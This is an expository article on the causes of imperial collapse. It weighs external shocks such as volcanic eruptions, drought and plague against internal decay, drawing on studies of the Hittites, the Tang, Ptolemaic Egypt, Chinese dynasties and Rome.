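# Outside Shocks and Internal Decay as Causes of the Fall of Empires

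## What it means for an empire to fall from outside or from within

Since antiquity, writers have proposed two broad kinds of causes for the fall of empires. Some point to events that struck the state from outside, such as drought, volcanic eruptions, epidemics and invasion. Others point to processes inside it, such as rivalry among its elites, a loss of the solidarity that once held its rulers together, or a treasury that could no longer pay the army. Most accounts of a particular empire combine the two, and the argument is about how much weight each deserves.

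People have argued longest about Rome. In the eighteenth century, Edward Gibbon traced Rome's decline to its own size and prosperity. In 2017, Kyle Harper, a classicist at the University of Oklahoma, argued that microbes, volcanoes and solar cycles mattered as much to Rome's fate as emperors and barbarians. Pisa Sánchez (2025) describes both views in *Is this the real reason the Roman Empire collapsed?* and says historians are nowhere near a consensus.

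### Demandt's 210 causes

In 1984 the German historian Alexander Demandt published *Der Fall Roms* ("The Fall of Rome"), a survey of all the explanations he could find for Rome's fall. According to Wirth's review, *Alexander Demandt, Der Fall Roms*, the book sorts more than 400 people and over 500 opinions into six types of explanation: religious, socio-economic, scientific, domestic political, cultural and foreign political. Demandt also drew up an alphabetical list of 210 causes. The English version, the University of Washington's *210 Reasons for decline of Roman Empire*, includes earthquakes, epidemics, lack of rainfall and the attack of the Huns, along with bankruptcy, civil war, the lack of an orderly imperial succession, gout and public baths.

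Some of the 210 entries on the list contradict each other, such as centralization and decentralization, militarism and pacifism, or excessive freedom and totalitarianism. Both entries in a pair might be true of different centuries or provinces, but the list gives no dates or weights that would let a reader check. Wirth observes that nobody can wholly refute any of the entries, and that one would have to multiply them with one another to see the full range of possible explanations.

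Categories such as nature, finance, politics and foreign affairs do not help much either, because a cause in one can have effects in the others. For example, a failed harvest can cut tax revenue and leave soldiers unpaid. The soldiers may then proclaim their general emperor, and when he marches on the capital, raiders cross the river he was guarding.

Counting opinions does not help either. Internal causes outnumber external ones in Demandt's collection, though Demandt himself leaned towards external causes and stressed the Germanic peoples. Wirth attributes the imbalance to what the surviving sources happen to cover, and adds that very few of the 400 writers knew the subject well. The collection does not specify what would have happened without a given cause, or what exactly "fell".

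### A dynasty, a state or a society

The mildest event that people call a fall is a change of ruling house, in which a new family or faction takes over the existing government and keeps it running. In 618, for example, Li Yuan, a general of China's Sui dynasty, took the throne and founded the Tang dynasty, which kept much of the Sui administrative system.

State termination is the end of a state, or of a dynasty that embodied one, as a sovereign body, whether or not its society breaks down. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, defines a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources by coercion from a territory's population and impose rules on it. The Akkadian Empire, which united Mesopotamia in the late third millennium BCE, ended in this sense, but Mesopotamian society continued. As Haldon, Chase and colleagues point out in *Demystifying Collapse*, the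 region returned to autonomous city-states, its normal condition, and the Third Dynasty of Ur reunified it soon afterward.

Societal collapse is a rapid, large loss of a society's political organisation, population or economic complexity. The Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest went through such crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE. According to an article on the website Resilience, population, maize and urban settlement declined in each crisis while violence rose.

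Scholars often group these outcomes together. Kemp lists the start and end dates of more than 440 states. An "end" may be a full collapse, a change of political form (such as Rome's passage from Republic to Empire) or a Chinese dynastic coup. He acknowledges that separating real collapses from replacements of the elite would make the data far more useful.

How strict the test for collapse should be is itself in dispute. Haldon and colleagues set four conditions:

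- the system loses its identity, because key institutions, social groups and economic relationships disappear;
- this happens within years or decades, and not over centuries;
- the consequences outlast the normal rhythms of the system and are irreversible;
- the society loses much of its "capital", meaning things like population, markets, knowledge and ways of governing.

They prefer the word "transformation" where these changes come slowly or at different times. By that standard, several famous cases are not collapses. The Khmer elite moved away from Angkor in the fifteenth century, but their empire continued with a different centre. They also make an awkward comparison with the Ottoman and Spanish empires, which lost power over two or three centuries, partly under the strain of a colder climate. Historians do not usually call that a collapse, because they have the records to follow it step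 by step. For earlier periods, the evidence is so thin that historians cover many lifetimes in a sentence, and the same sort of change looks sudden.

Requiring collapse to be irreversible seems too strict, though, because it would exclude a society that lost half its people and recovered two centuries later. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter's older definition requires only the rapid loss of a level of social and political complexity that had lasted more than a couple of generations. The University of British Columbia's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* instead defines collapse as a widespread loss of the capacity to meet basic needs. By that definition, the Classic Maya collapsed if their cities emptied because people died of hunger, disease and war, but adapted if people left for better opportunities elsewhere.

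What counts as evidence depends on how a study defines an empire's fall. A palace coup can end a dynasty in a year of good harvests, and a drought can empty a province while the dynasty stays in power.

### Shock, decay, resilience and trigger

An exogenous shock is a damaging event that occurs regardless of the state's internal condition. Endogenous decay is a gradual loss of strength caused by the way the state itself works, for example through growing conflict among its elites. A state's resilience is the size of the largest shock it can survive. A trigger is the event that starts the final crisis, as distinct from the weakness that made that crisis fatal.

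In a simple model, a state has resilience *R* in a given year and faces a shock of size *S*. The state ends in the first year in which *S* is greater than *R*. Decay is a fall in *R*. A state can therefore end because *S* is exceptionally large, or because *R* has fallen so far that an ordinary shock is enough. In reality, shocks also lower *R*. An epidemic, for example, kills taxpayers and recruits, which leaves the army weaker for the next war.

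Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist quoted in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), says outside events are often "just triggers that are effective, or not, depending on the internal dynamics" of a society. The study he was discussing, *The vulnerability of aging states*, similarly argues that what shapes a state's resilience to conquests, coups, earthquakes and droughts matters as much as the events themselves, which are easy to spot.

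Resilience is much harder to see. Historians often infer that a state was weak from the fact that it fell, which is circular. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, could avoid this because they had yearly records of building activity and climate over eight centuries, and hardly any empire has left records that good. They looked for statistical signs of fragility before five known transformations and concluded that a loss of resilience systematically preceded collapse.

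### Where "outside" begins

Whether an event counts as exogenous depends on where one draws the boundary of the state. A volcanic eruption is clearly exogenous, since no government can cause one. Frontier wars are much harder to classify. People beyond the border may buy weapons from the empire, serve in its armies and come home with its training. Their chiefs may use imperial subsidies to build up a following. After some generations, scattered bands can become a confederation strong enough to seize a province. Because the empire helped to create this force, the attackers are only partly external. Several of Demandt's entries are hard to classify for the same reason, among them barbarization, the mercenary system and "imprudent policy toward buffer states". Timing raises a similar difficulty, because neighbours who wait for a civil war before they attack are responding to the state's internal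 condition.

Disease also has both outside and internal causes, since a germ may arrive from abroad but the empire's cities and roads affect how far it spreads. Pisa Sánchez quotes Harper's argument that Rome's dense cities, altered landscapes and long-distance connections created a distinct microbial ecology.

The damage done by bad weather depends partly on choices people have already made. Haldon and colleagues note that a society's responses to its environment can make floods or crop failures more or less common. Their example from medieval Gaelic Ireland concerns exposure to severe winters, which repeatedly killed large numbers of cattle. Farmers made little effort to store winter fodder, although this worked well in neighbouring Britain and they almost certainly knew about it. This may have been a reasonable gamble, since most Irish winters were mild and cattle raiding rewarded herds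 that could move. The cold was exogenous, but the size of the losses depended partly on how people farmed. The definition of an exogenous shock therefore covers the event and not the damage, so it includes a lack of rain but not the whole of the famine that follows.

### Two counterfactual questions

Instead of asking for a list of causes, one can ask two things about any particular fall:

1. Would a sound state have survived this shock?
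2. Would this state have fallen soon without it?

The "sound state" in the first question has the same size and technology as the real one but is in good working order. In the second question, only the shock is removed. The usual poor harvests, border raids and disputed successions remain, because no state is free of them. "Soon" means within about a generation. The question needs a time limit because every state falls eventually.

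| Would a sound state have survived? | Would this state have fallen soon anyway? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Decay was the main cause. The shock was a trigger and set the date. |
| Yes | No | The fall needed both the weakness and the shock. |
| No | No | The shock was enough by itself. |
| No | Yes | Either was enough, and the shock came first. |

Suppose a well-run kingdom stores enough grain to survive three failed harvests in a row, but a neglected kingdom has only enough for one. Two harvests fail and the neglected kingdom falls. A well-run kingdom would have survived, so the answer to the first question is yes. If the neglected kingdom was otherwise solvent and peaceful, it would probably have lasted for decades without the famine, so its fall required both the neglect and the bad harvests. If its army had gone unpaid for years and two generals were raising rival forces,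 the famine only made it fall sooner. Suppose instead that five harvests fail. Even full granaries would not have saved the kingdom, so the neglect made no difference to the outcome in either case.

Much of the dispute over whether empires fall from external or internal causes concerns empires that would not have fallen without both. Each side can show that its own cause was necessary, but is wrong to think that this rules out the other cause. There is no sensible way to assign each cause a percentage of such a fall.

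Nobody can rerun history, so the answers have to come from comparison. For the first question, the useful comparisons are with similar shocks that the same state survived earlier, or with neighbours that survived the same shock. Haldon and colleagues cite Kültepe, a Bronze Age trading town in central Anatolia. The climate there turned dry around 2200 BCE, but the first signs that the settlement was shrinking date from about 1970, and people did not abandon it until around 1700. Survivors like this are easy to overlook. *Navigating polycrisis* criticizes research on past environmental crises for repeatedly returning to a few well-known cases of apparent collapse. Such a sample cannot answer the first question, because it leaves out the societies that survived.

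Answering the second question requires signs of decline that date from before the shock. The question also lets evidence inform an old philosophical disagreement. In *Untergänge Roms*, Kempe (2004) finds that interpretations of Rome's fall differ in how they separate contingency (what could easily have gone otherwise) from necessity.

### Dating past climate

Both questions assume that the order of events is known. For climate, that order comes from natural archives.

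Trees outside the tropics usually add one ring a year, and the width of the ring varies with growing conditions. Researchers match the sequence of wide and narrow rings in living trees with overlapping sequences in old timber to extend the count back centuries or millennia. Büntgen, Wacker and colleagues (2018) checked this method worldwide in *Tree rings reveal globally coherent signature of cosmogenic radiocarbon events*. The amount of radiocarbon (a radioactive form of carbon) in the atmosphere jumped in 774 and 993 CE, probably because of bursts of particles from the Sun, and growing trees took it up. The team measured 484 single rings and found the jumps in the right years in all 44 tree-ring records, which came from five continents.

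Ice cores also have yearly layers, which form as snow builds up on Greenland and Antarctica. Large eruptions leave sulfate in the ice, so a core records volcanic activity. Some layers are ambiguous, however, and *Multiradionuclide evidence for the solar origin of the cosmic-ray events* explains that the counting errors add up.

Stalagmites and other cave deposits grow as dripping water leaves minerals behind, and the chemistry of each layer gives evidence of past rainfall. Researchers date the layers by measuring how much uranium has decayed into thorium, which happens at a known rate. The margin of error can range from a few years to many decades, depending on the sample.

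Small dating errors can reverse a conclusion about cause. Older ice-core chronologies put two large eruptions in 529 and 533 CE. No cooling seemed to follow them, while a cold period from 536 to 550 had no eruption to explain it. Morton (2015) reports in *Solar flare calibration reveals past patterns of volcanism and cooling* that researchers led by Michael Sigl used a radiocarbon event of the 770s, found in both ice and tree rings, to align the two records. This moved the eruptions to 536 and 540, so that cooling directly followed them. According to *Lunar eclipses illuminate timing and climate impact of medieval volcanism*, cooling recorded in tree rings began 6 to 17 months after five eruptions whose dates are known, a delay several times shorter than the seven-year error in the older chronologies.

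Agreement between sources can mislead too. Scholars once dated the eruption of Taupō in New Zealand to just before 186 CE because Roman and Chinese writers described strange skies around then, and a sulfate peak in Greenland ice from the 180s seemed to confirm it. Later work disproved the match. *Volcanic glass from the 1.8 ka Taupō eruption (New Zealand)*, by Piva, Barker and colleagues (2023), reports glass from the volcano in Antarctic ice from about 230, which supports a radiocarbon date of 232, give or take ten years.

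Coincidences like this are easy to find. PAGES Magazine (2015) counts more than 100 eruptions in the ice since Roman times, roughly one every twenty years. If eruptions came at random at that rate, and a historian counted any eruption within ten years before or after a dynasty's end as a match, about 63 per cent of dynasties would have a match by chance. With a limit of one year before or after, about 10 per cent would.

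The political dates of the earliest empires are also uncertain. Haldon and colleagues note that scholars give a range of dates for the end of the Akkadian Empire, so whether it coincided with a drought depends partly on which date one picks. In the later case of Babylon, a tablet of Venus observations suggests that viewing conditions were poor in the twelfth and thirteenth years of King Ammisaduqa's reign, possibly because of volcanic dust. *Integrated Tree-Ring-Radiocarbon High-Resolution Timeframe to Resolve Earlier Second Millennium BCE Mesopotamian Chronology* finds that under one of the competing chronologies those years fall in 1627–1626 BCE, when trees around the northern hemisphere grew abnormally. Under another chronology, the dates of his reign change and those years no longer match the abnormal growth.

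## Drought, cold and volcanic eruptions

A drought or a cold summer can end a state only if it ruins harvests, the lost harvests leave the government short of grain and money, and that shortage leads to revolt, flight or military defeat. Farmers and governments could interrupt this sequence at several points, and often did.

Volcanic eruptions are one of the most important causes of sudden cold and drought. Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021) describe the mechanism in *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes*. An explosive eruption can throw sulfurous gas high into the atmosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight for a year or two. Summers become cooler, less water evaporates from the sea, and the monsoon rains weaken. Crops may then face cold and drought in the same growing season.

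### From a failed harvest to a failed government

The damage a dry year does to the harvest depends partly on what farmers have planted. Wheat needs about 300 mm of rain a year, and cereals usually fail in the Near East below about 250 mm, according to *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023). Millet copes with drought much better. Farmers can also irrigate their fields or spread their risks. *Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict* (Manning, Ludlow and colleagues, 2017) gives examples from Egypt under the Ptolemies, the Greek dynasty that ruled from 305 to 30 BCE. Farmers there sowed wheat and barley together, and families divided their land into scattered plots so that one poor flood would not ruin all of it.

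A lost harvest leads to famine only when the stores run out. Traditional farmers around the Mediterranean aimed to store enough for one bad year, so two or three failures in a row were far more dangerous than one. When the stores ran out, people depended on grain from elsewhere, which was practical to move in bulk mainly by ship. Ptolemy III bought grain abroad when the Nile flood failed in the 240s BCE, and a priestly decree praised him for giving up much of his revenue to do it. The Hittites of central Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, could not do the same because their heartland was too far from the sea.

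The harvest was also the tax base of most agrarian states. A government could help farmers by taxing them less, but it then had less to spend on its army. *Persistent humid climate favored the Qin and Western Han Dynasties in China* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Han government responded to a severe drought in 158 BCE, which came with plagues of locusts and borers. The government reduced taxes and tributes, handed out grain, cut its own spending and allowed people to buy and sell official positions. The dynasty lasted more than 150 years after the drought. A government already at war would have found such measures much harder to sustain, because soldiers and hungry taxpayers would have needed the same grain.

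If relief fails, people may rebel or leave their land, and hungry neighbours may start raiding. Whether any of this brings down the government depends on politics, including whether a rival is ready to take over, and on people's beliefs. Under the Chinese doctrine of the mandate of heaven, rulers who failed their people lost their divine right to govern, so rebels could present a drought as proof that the dynasty had lost its mandate. Eruptions could strengthen their case, since volcanic dust dims the sun and darkens lunar eclipses.

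### Three dry years and the end of the Hittite Empire

The Hittites were a major power from about 1650 BCE until their empire broke up around 1200. Excavations now indicate that the royal administration left the capital, Hattusa, before the city burned, although scholars had long assumed that attackers destroyed it. The kingdom had already survived plague, usurpers and repeated invasions, so it is not obvious why it failed this time.

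Sturt Manning and colleagues looked for evidence of drought in juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 km west of Hattusa. They used 23 samples from about 18 trees, in a tree-ring sequence running from 1775 to 748 BCE, give or take three years. These junipers grow less when late spring and summer are dry. A weather station near Gordion recorded less than 250 mm of rain in 6.25 per cent of years between 1929 and 2009. After correcting for the age of the trees, the team therefore treated the 6.25 per cent of ancient years with the weakest growth as years when the harvest probably failed.

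Three of these years came in a row, in 1198–1196 BCE. The trees show no other run of even two between about 1270 and 1135 BCE. The years that followed were also poor, and at least half of the twelve years from 1198 to 1187 were among the driest fifth of the record. The team also measured carbon isotopes in the wood of four trees. Their balance changes when trees close their leaf pores to save water. The measurements indicated dry conditions from about 1232 to 1192, with one of the driest spells around 1195. Several Hittite-era texts from the thirteenth century mention famine or grain shortages.

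Manning's team says the drought contributed to the collapse but did not cause it alone, and that they "lack the evidence to establish direct causation". They cannot calculate rainfall from the ring widths because no junipers grow near Gordion today to compare them with.

The timing of the drought fits the end of the empire well, but not conclusively. The last known Hittite king came to the throne around 1207 BCE, and an Egyptian inscription from either 1188 or 1177 lists the Hittites among the peoples already overthrown, so the empire could have ended at any time within a span of twenty or thirty years. The 701 years the team analysed contain three runs of three very dry years. At that rate, a thirty-year period would have about a one-in-eight chance of including such a run.

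The Hittites also ruled central Anatolia during one of the other runs of dry years, in 1494–1492 BCE, and their kingdom survived. The evidence for those years comes from fewer trees, and the kingdom was not yet the empire it later became. But if the drought was as severe as it appears, three failed harvests were not always enough to end a Hittite state. Something else, such as the political tensions that grew during the thirteenth century, had probably made the later state more vulnerable.

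### Feeding the late Tang frontier

Historians know far more about the final decades of the Tang dynasty, which ruled China from 618 to 907 CE. In *Hydroclimatic instability accelerated the socio-political decline of the Tang Dynasty*, Kempf, Depaermentier and colleagues (2025) built a computer model of the routes that carried grain to the dynasty's northern armies between 800 and 907.

They argue that the dynasty had made its food supply more fragile. Northern farmers had shifted from millet towards wheat and rice just as the climate became cooler and drier. The government also kept tens of thousands of soldiers in forts along the northern bend of the Yellow River, where farming was difficult. By the mid-eighth century, the army's own farms supplied only about 20 per cent of its provisions. Most of the rest came from state purchases and long-distance transport.

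The team used tree-ring estimates of the Yellow River's flow to divide the period into 53 intervals, some dry and some prone to flooding. For each interval, the model calculated the easiest routes between farming regions, administrative centres and forts, avoiding deserts in dry years and flood plains in wet ones. The last stage, from the administrative centres to the forts, was the most vulnerable because it was long and exposed to both drought and flooding. Rainfall and river flow dropped sharply after 900, and other researchers, using historical records, have rated the harvests around that time as very poor.

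Kempf and colleagues present climate as one of several causes and warn against applying their result to other states. They also acknowledge that the modelled network may be too simple. By this time warlords controlled several of its centres and kept their own armies and taxes, so grain may not have moved as the model assumes. The model's maps of rainfall and temperature come from 1980–2018, and only the changes in river flow come from the Tang period.

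The model makes it plausible that the forts were hard to supply. But it does not use records of how much grain reached them, so it cannot show that the soldiers went hungry or that their hunger weakened the court. The timing also counts against drought as the decisive cause. The Huang Chao rebellion had already wrecked the dynasty's power in the 880s, and two decades of coups and raids followed. The Tang would probably have fallen soon even without the drought after 900. Floods and poor harvests earlier in the ninth century may have done more lasting damage, but the dynasty survived them by more than sixty years.

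### The charge of environmental determinism

Critics see a risk of environmental determinism, the belief that climate or geography determines what happens to a society, in this kind of research. The belief was popular among geographers in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the review *Environmental Historical Geographies* notes that some recent work on the effects of climate seems to revive it.

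The geographer Karl Butzer, one of the best-known critics, compared five Old World cases in *Collapse, environment, and society* (2012) and concluded that collapse has many causes and is rarely abrupt. He warned that researchers who concentrate on stresses such as drought may underestimate how environmental and political conditions interact. The University of Texas at Austin's *It's Not the End of the World…* gives two examples of the views he opposed: the anthropologist Harvey Weiss's 2001 claim that sudden climate change caused many past collapses, and Jared Diamond's 2005 bestseller *Collapse*, which brought similar ideas to a wide audience.

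Haldon and colleagues object that such accounts leave out the people involved. How people respond to a drought depends on what they think is happening and what they think they can do about it, and tree rings record neither. Talk of collapse can also misrepresent what people lived through. In the late Roman west, for example, most people went on living much as before between occasional disasters, and many saw the new kingdoms as a continuation of the old order.

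Other critics point to societies that coped. In *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change*, Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2021) accept that climate change was sometimes destructive, but they identified five ways in which populations in numerous case studies survived climatic pressure and often did well.

Neither the Hittite study nor the Tang study claims that climate acted alone, but a single case is still weak evidence that climate contributed. Every period has some bad weather and some political trouble, so one case in which they coincide cannot show whether the state would have lasted without the bad weather.

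### Eruptions as a natural experiment

Repeated eruptions offer a way around this problem because their timing has nothing to do with politics. They resemble a medical trial in which patients are chosen for treatment at random, so that the treated and untreated groups otherwise differ only by chance. A disputed succession might happen to follow one eruption, but there is no reason for disputed successions to follow most of them. If revolts or collapses are consistently more common after eruptions, the eruptions are probably part of the cause. Joseph Manning and colleagues make this argument at the start of their study of Ptolemaic Egypt.

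Egypt suits the method because its harvests depended on the Nile's summer flood, which officials measured for centuries. The team first used river gauge readings for the years 622 to 1902 CE. Floods averaged 22 cm lower in years with a large eruption, and the drop increased with the strength of the eruption, reaching 61 cm for the strongest group. For the Ptolemaic period, the team had descriptions of the flood in 96 years, mostly from Greek papyri. These also indicated poorer floods around the time of eruptions.

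They then compared the dates of eruptions and political events. The 260 years they analysed included 16 eruption years and 10 revolts against Ptolemaic rule. Three revolts began in an eruption year and another five within two years of one. If the revolts had started at random times, on average fewer than one would have begun in an eruption year.

Eruptions also coincided with the end of wars. The Ptolemies fought nine wars against the Seleucid Empire, their main rival in the Near East. Three ended in an eruption year and two more ended two years after one, but the team found no link between eruptions and the start of wars. Poor floods could explain this pattern if they forced kings to bring their armies home. In 245 BCE, between eruptions in 247 and 244, unrest in Egypt led Ptolemy III to break off a very successful campaign that had reached Babylon.

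The evidence linking eruptions to revolts is stronger than the evidence linking them to land sales. The team looked for links in the year of an eruption and in each of the eight years before and after it. With 17 tests for each type of event, about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck. Revolts peaked two years after an eruption. Luck alone would produce a peak that large less than 0.1 per cent of the time, although the peak rests on only ten revolts. Families sold more land in the first, fourth, fifth and seventh years after eruptions, and there is no clear reason for the gaps.

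One research team describes poor Nile floods as a trigger for revolt in Ptolemaic Egypt, which already had heavy taxes, costly armies and tension between Egyptians and their Greek rulers. The researchers warn against treating their result as proof that climate was the only cause. The dynasty survived these revolts and lasted nearly three centuries, including 18 eruption years. It fell only after Rome defeated Cleopatra's fleet in 31 BCE. In the previous decade, following eruptions in 46 and 44 BCE, Egypt had suffered famine, plague and repeated Nile failures, and Cleopatra had released grain from the state's reserves.

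### Eruptions and the end of Chinese dynasties

Chinese history includes many states with well-dated ends, which researchers need to test whether eruptions are linked to the end of states. Gao and colleagues used 56 reference works to list 68 dynasties and kingdoms that ended between 1 and 1911 CE. Sources disagreed about the date in 44 cases, so the team used the date cited most often. The list includes great dynasties such as the Tang as well as short-lived regional kingdoms. Some ended in mass violence, while others gave way to a new ruling family that kept much of the old bureaucracy, so the study is about the end of states more than the collapse of societies.

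The team compared these dates with 156 eruptions recorded in polar ice. For each collapse, they counted eruptions from ten years before it to two years after, a window of 13 years. The two later years allow for small dating errors. At least one eruption fell within the window for 62 of the 68 collapses.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because eruptions are frequent enough to produce many matches by chance. With 156 eruptions, or roughly one every 12 years, about 44 of the 68 windows would include at least one even if the eruptions came at random. The test is whether the link is closer than chance would produce.

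Gao and colleagues tested this by moving the 68 collapses to random dates 10,000 times and counting the eruptions around them each time. The real dates had more eruptions around them than almost all of the random sets, and the probability of such a result by chance was 0.0005. Periods of the same length further before or after the collapses did not have a comparable excess of eruptions.

The result stayed significant at the 5 per cent level for every window length from 3 to 13 years. Eruptions 11 to 25 years before a collapse showed no significant link to it. The effect of an eruption therefore seems to last about a decade, which is long enough for a government to use up its reserves but counts against the idea that one eruption regularly starts a decline lasting generations.

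The probability of 0.0005 may be somewhat too low. Many of the collapses happened close together while China was divided. For example, the Min kingdom fell in 945 and the Later Jin in 946, so the same eruptions count towards both. If the random dates did not preserve this clustering, the test treated the collapses as more independent than they were.

A low probability also does not measure the size of the effect. By the rough calculation above, about 18 more collapses had an eruption nearby than chance would predict. Even if eruptions caused all 18, most of the 68 collapses would have had other causes. The study did not measure harvests or tax revenue, so it supports a link between eruptions and collapse but does not show which steps connected them.

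### Small eruptions, large eruptions and prior warfare

If eruptions help cause collapses, weak states should fall after smaller eruptions than strong states do. Gao and colleagues tested this using the number of wars in China each year from 850 to 1911 as a measure of existing stress. The period includes 25 of the collapses.

For each collapse, the study compared the amount of volcanic sulfate in Greenland ice, which indicates how strongly the eruptions could affect the climate, with the number of wars in the years before. It used the Spearman rank correlation, which ranges from −1, when one measure always falls as the other rises, to +1, when the two always rise together. The correlation was −0.407 when it counted wars over the previous 11 years, meaning that dynasties that fell after small eruptions tended to have experienced more war beforehand than those that fell after large ones. For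 years without a collapse, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.066.

This pattern fits the simple model of shock and resilience described earlier. Of the 25 collapses, the Yuan dynasty's in 1368 followed the most warfare and had no apparent volcanic influence. The Western Liao fell in 1211 after much less warfare but substantial volcanic activity. Some cases do not fit, including the Ming, which fell in 1644 after both a major eruption and a great deal of war.

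The evidence here is weaker than for the overall link between eruptions and collapse. There are only 25 cases, and −0.407 is the strongest of the results for different periods before the collapse, although the others were also negative. The count of wars also covers the whole region, so a dynasty may have been at peace in a decade when its neighbours were fighting.

The study uses "ultimate" and "proximate" differently from most writers, who call the immediate cause proximate and the deeper one ultimate. It calls a small eruption that finishes off a stressed dynasty the "ultimate" cause of the collapse, and a large eruption that strikes a more stable one the "proximate" cause. Francis Ludlow, a co-author, told the Earth science magazine Eos (2022) that "ultimate" here meant more or less "a final nail in the coffin". In the terms defined earlier, the small eruption is a trigger. Kempf and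 colleagues follow the common usage in their study of the Tang.

Some of the largest eruptions of the past two thousand years did not bring down any Chinese dynasty. Gao and colleagues list an eruption of unknown location in 626, Samalas in 1257, Huaynaputina in 1600 and Tambora in 1815. The Tang dynasty was eight years old in 626 and lasted almost three more centuries. The Ming lasted 44 years after Huaynaputina, and the Qing nearly a century after Tambora. Fan Ka Wai, a historian at City University of Hong Kong who was not involved in the study, told Eos that he did not believe every explosive eruption would affect the fall of a dynasty.

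These four eruptions were among the most powerful, but none brought down a dynasty, so a big enough eruption does not always end a state. They also complicate the study's suggestion that large eruptions can bring down dynasties that are not already under much stress. Part of the explanation may be that sulfate in Greenland is only a rough guide to grain losses in China. Gao and colleagues also stress that an eruption is dangerous only when a society is vulnerable to it, and the number of recent wars is an incomplete measure of vulnerability because a dynasty at peace could still have empty granaries.

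## Epidemics

A population that loses a fifth or a third of its people to an epidemic needs generations to recover, and longer if the disease returns, whereas one or two good harvests can refill the granaries after a drought. The plague that reached the Mediterranean in 541 CE returned in another 14 to 21 waves over the next two centuries, according to *The Natural and Clinical History of Plague*.

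### How mass death weakens a state

When an epidemic kills farmers, the government collects less tax, but the army needs as many men as before to hold the frontier. Workers also become scarce, so soldiers and builders can ask for more pay. Suppose a government collects 10 million coins a year and spends 9 million, 6 million of it on the army. If a fifth of the taxpayers die and each soldier's pay rises by a quarter, revenue falls to 8 million and spending rises to 10.5 million. The government can shrink the army, tax the survivors more heavily or put less gold in its coins, but each of these causes other problems.

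An epidemic can leave a large city hungry even when there is enough food, because the city depends on carters, sailors, millers and bakers to supply it. The historian Procopius, who was in Constantinople when plague arrived in 542, wrote that nearly all work stopped and that people went hungry in a city that normally had plenty.

An epidemic can also kill a ruler and his heirs within weeks, which may do more political damage than thousands of deaths in the villages. Kavad II of Persia had his brothers killed when he took power in 628, then died within the year, reportedly of plague. More than half a dozen rulers and claimants followed him in about four years.

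The survivors of an epidemic may be better off, however. Each has more land, and they can abandon the poorest fields. Suppose that 10 per cent more workers would bring in a harvest only about 6 per cent larger. By the same rule, if a third of the workers die, the harvest falls by about 22 per cent but the harvest per head rises by about 18 per cent. If each person needs 70 per cent of the old harvest per head to live on, the total surplus grows slightly, from 30 to about 32 per cent of the old harvest. The government could in theory collect as much as before from fewer people, but the survivors may keep the gain, because landlords now have to compete for workers who can leave.

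*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* describes two effects of plague on the Byzantine (eastern Roman) Empire. In the short run, plague reduced farm output, trade and tax revenue, which led to a military crisis. In the longer run, real wages and incomes per head rose, as they did again after the Black Death. A state that survives the first years may therefore have a richer population to tax, unless the disease returns too often.

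### Harper's argument about Rome

Kyle Harper argues in *The Fate of Rome* (2017) that disease played the leading role in the empire's decline, and he summarises the argument in Smithsonian magazine's *How Climate Change and Plague Helped Bring Down the Roman Empire*. Rome grew while the weather was unusually warm, wet and stable, and its population peaked at about 75 million in the second century. Its dense, well-connected cities then helped new germs spread.

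Three pandemics followed. The Antonine plague of the 160s, probably smallpox, ended a long period of Roman dominance. The Plague of Cyprian, whose cause is unknown, threw the empire into crisis in the mid-third century. The empire recovered both times, though in a changed form. Then bubonic plague struck under Justinian, who ruled from Constantinople and was trying to win back the lost western provinces. Harper thinks trading ships brought in the bacterium, rats living on the empire's grain spread it, and it killed "maybe half the population". He connects the outbreak to the volcanic cooling of the 530s and 540s, but *Past pandemics and climate variability across the Mediterranean* finds no simple relationship between cold summers and ancient pandemics.

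Harper's critics accept that historians should take the environment into account. But in their three-part review, *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*, Haldon, Elton and colleagues object that his chapter on the Justinianic plague relies on rhetoric more than evidence. They also say he overlooked a major controversy over whether the Antonine plague was a severe economic blow, as historians including Richard Duncan-Jones and Walter Scheidel believe. According to *Comparative SIR/SEIR modeling of the Antonine Plague in Rome*, nobody has yet found molecular evidence of what caused the epidemic.

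The order of events also limits what the Justinianic plague can explain. The last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476, and the plague began 65 years later. Justinian's armies completed their conquest of Italy in the 550s, after the first wave. The empire lost Syria and Egypt to Arab armies in the 630s and 640s, soon after a quarter-century war with Persia. Plague may have left the empire with fewer taxpayers and recruits for those wars, but many other causes could have contributed in the ninety years between the first outbreak and the Arab conquests.

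### Looking for a break in 541

Estimates of the death toll vary widely. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* describes a "maximalist" view in which the plague killed between a quarter and half of the eastern empire's population, or 15 to 100 million people, in a few years. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports a lower estimate of 20 per cent, or about 5.6 million people. This estimate applies Constantinople's estimated death rate to the whole empire, though a crowded port probably suffered more than most places.

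In *The Justinianic Plague*, Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) tested the high estimates of the death toll. They reasoned that so many deaths should have left visible changes in several independent kinds of evidence. One test covered every text in a recent catalogue of ancient plague outbreaks. They explain in *Did the Justinianic Plague kill millions of people in antiquity?* (TheScienceBreaker) that they counted the words each author spent on the plague and noted whether he described detailed symptoms, a single symptom or none. Most authors gave it very few words and little or no description. Most surviving texts from the period do not mention plague at all.

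They also compared the years before and after 541 in other kinds of evidence:

- The number of inscriptions, many of them dedications of buildings, did not fall.
- Egyptians went on producing papyri, such as contracts and tax documents, in similar quantities.
- Coins continued to circulate as before.
- Graves holding more than one person became more common, but the increase began well before the plague.
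- The amount of cereal pollen in lake mud, a sign of how much grain people were growing, did not change.

The team concluded that the plague hit some cities hard and missed many others, and that its effect on the total population was "inconsequential". Janet Kay, who worked on the burials, points out in Princeton University's *Maybe the first plague wasn’t that bad, say researchers* (2019) that the Black Death did change how people disposed of corpses. This suggests that burial evidence can reveal a catastrophe.

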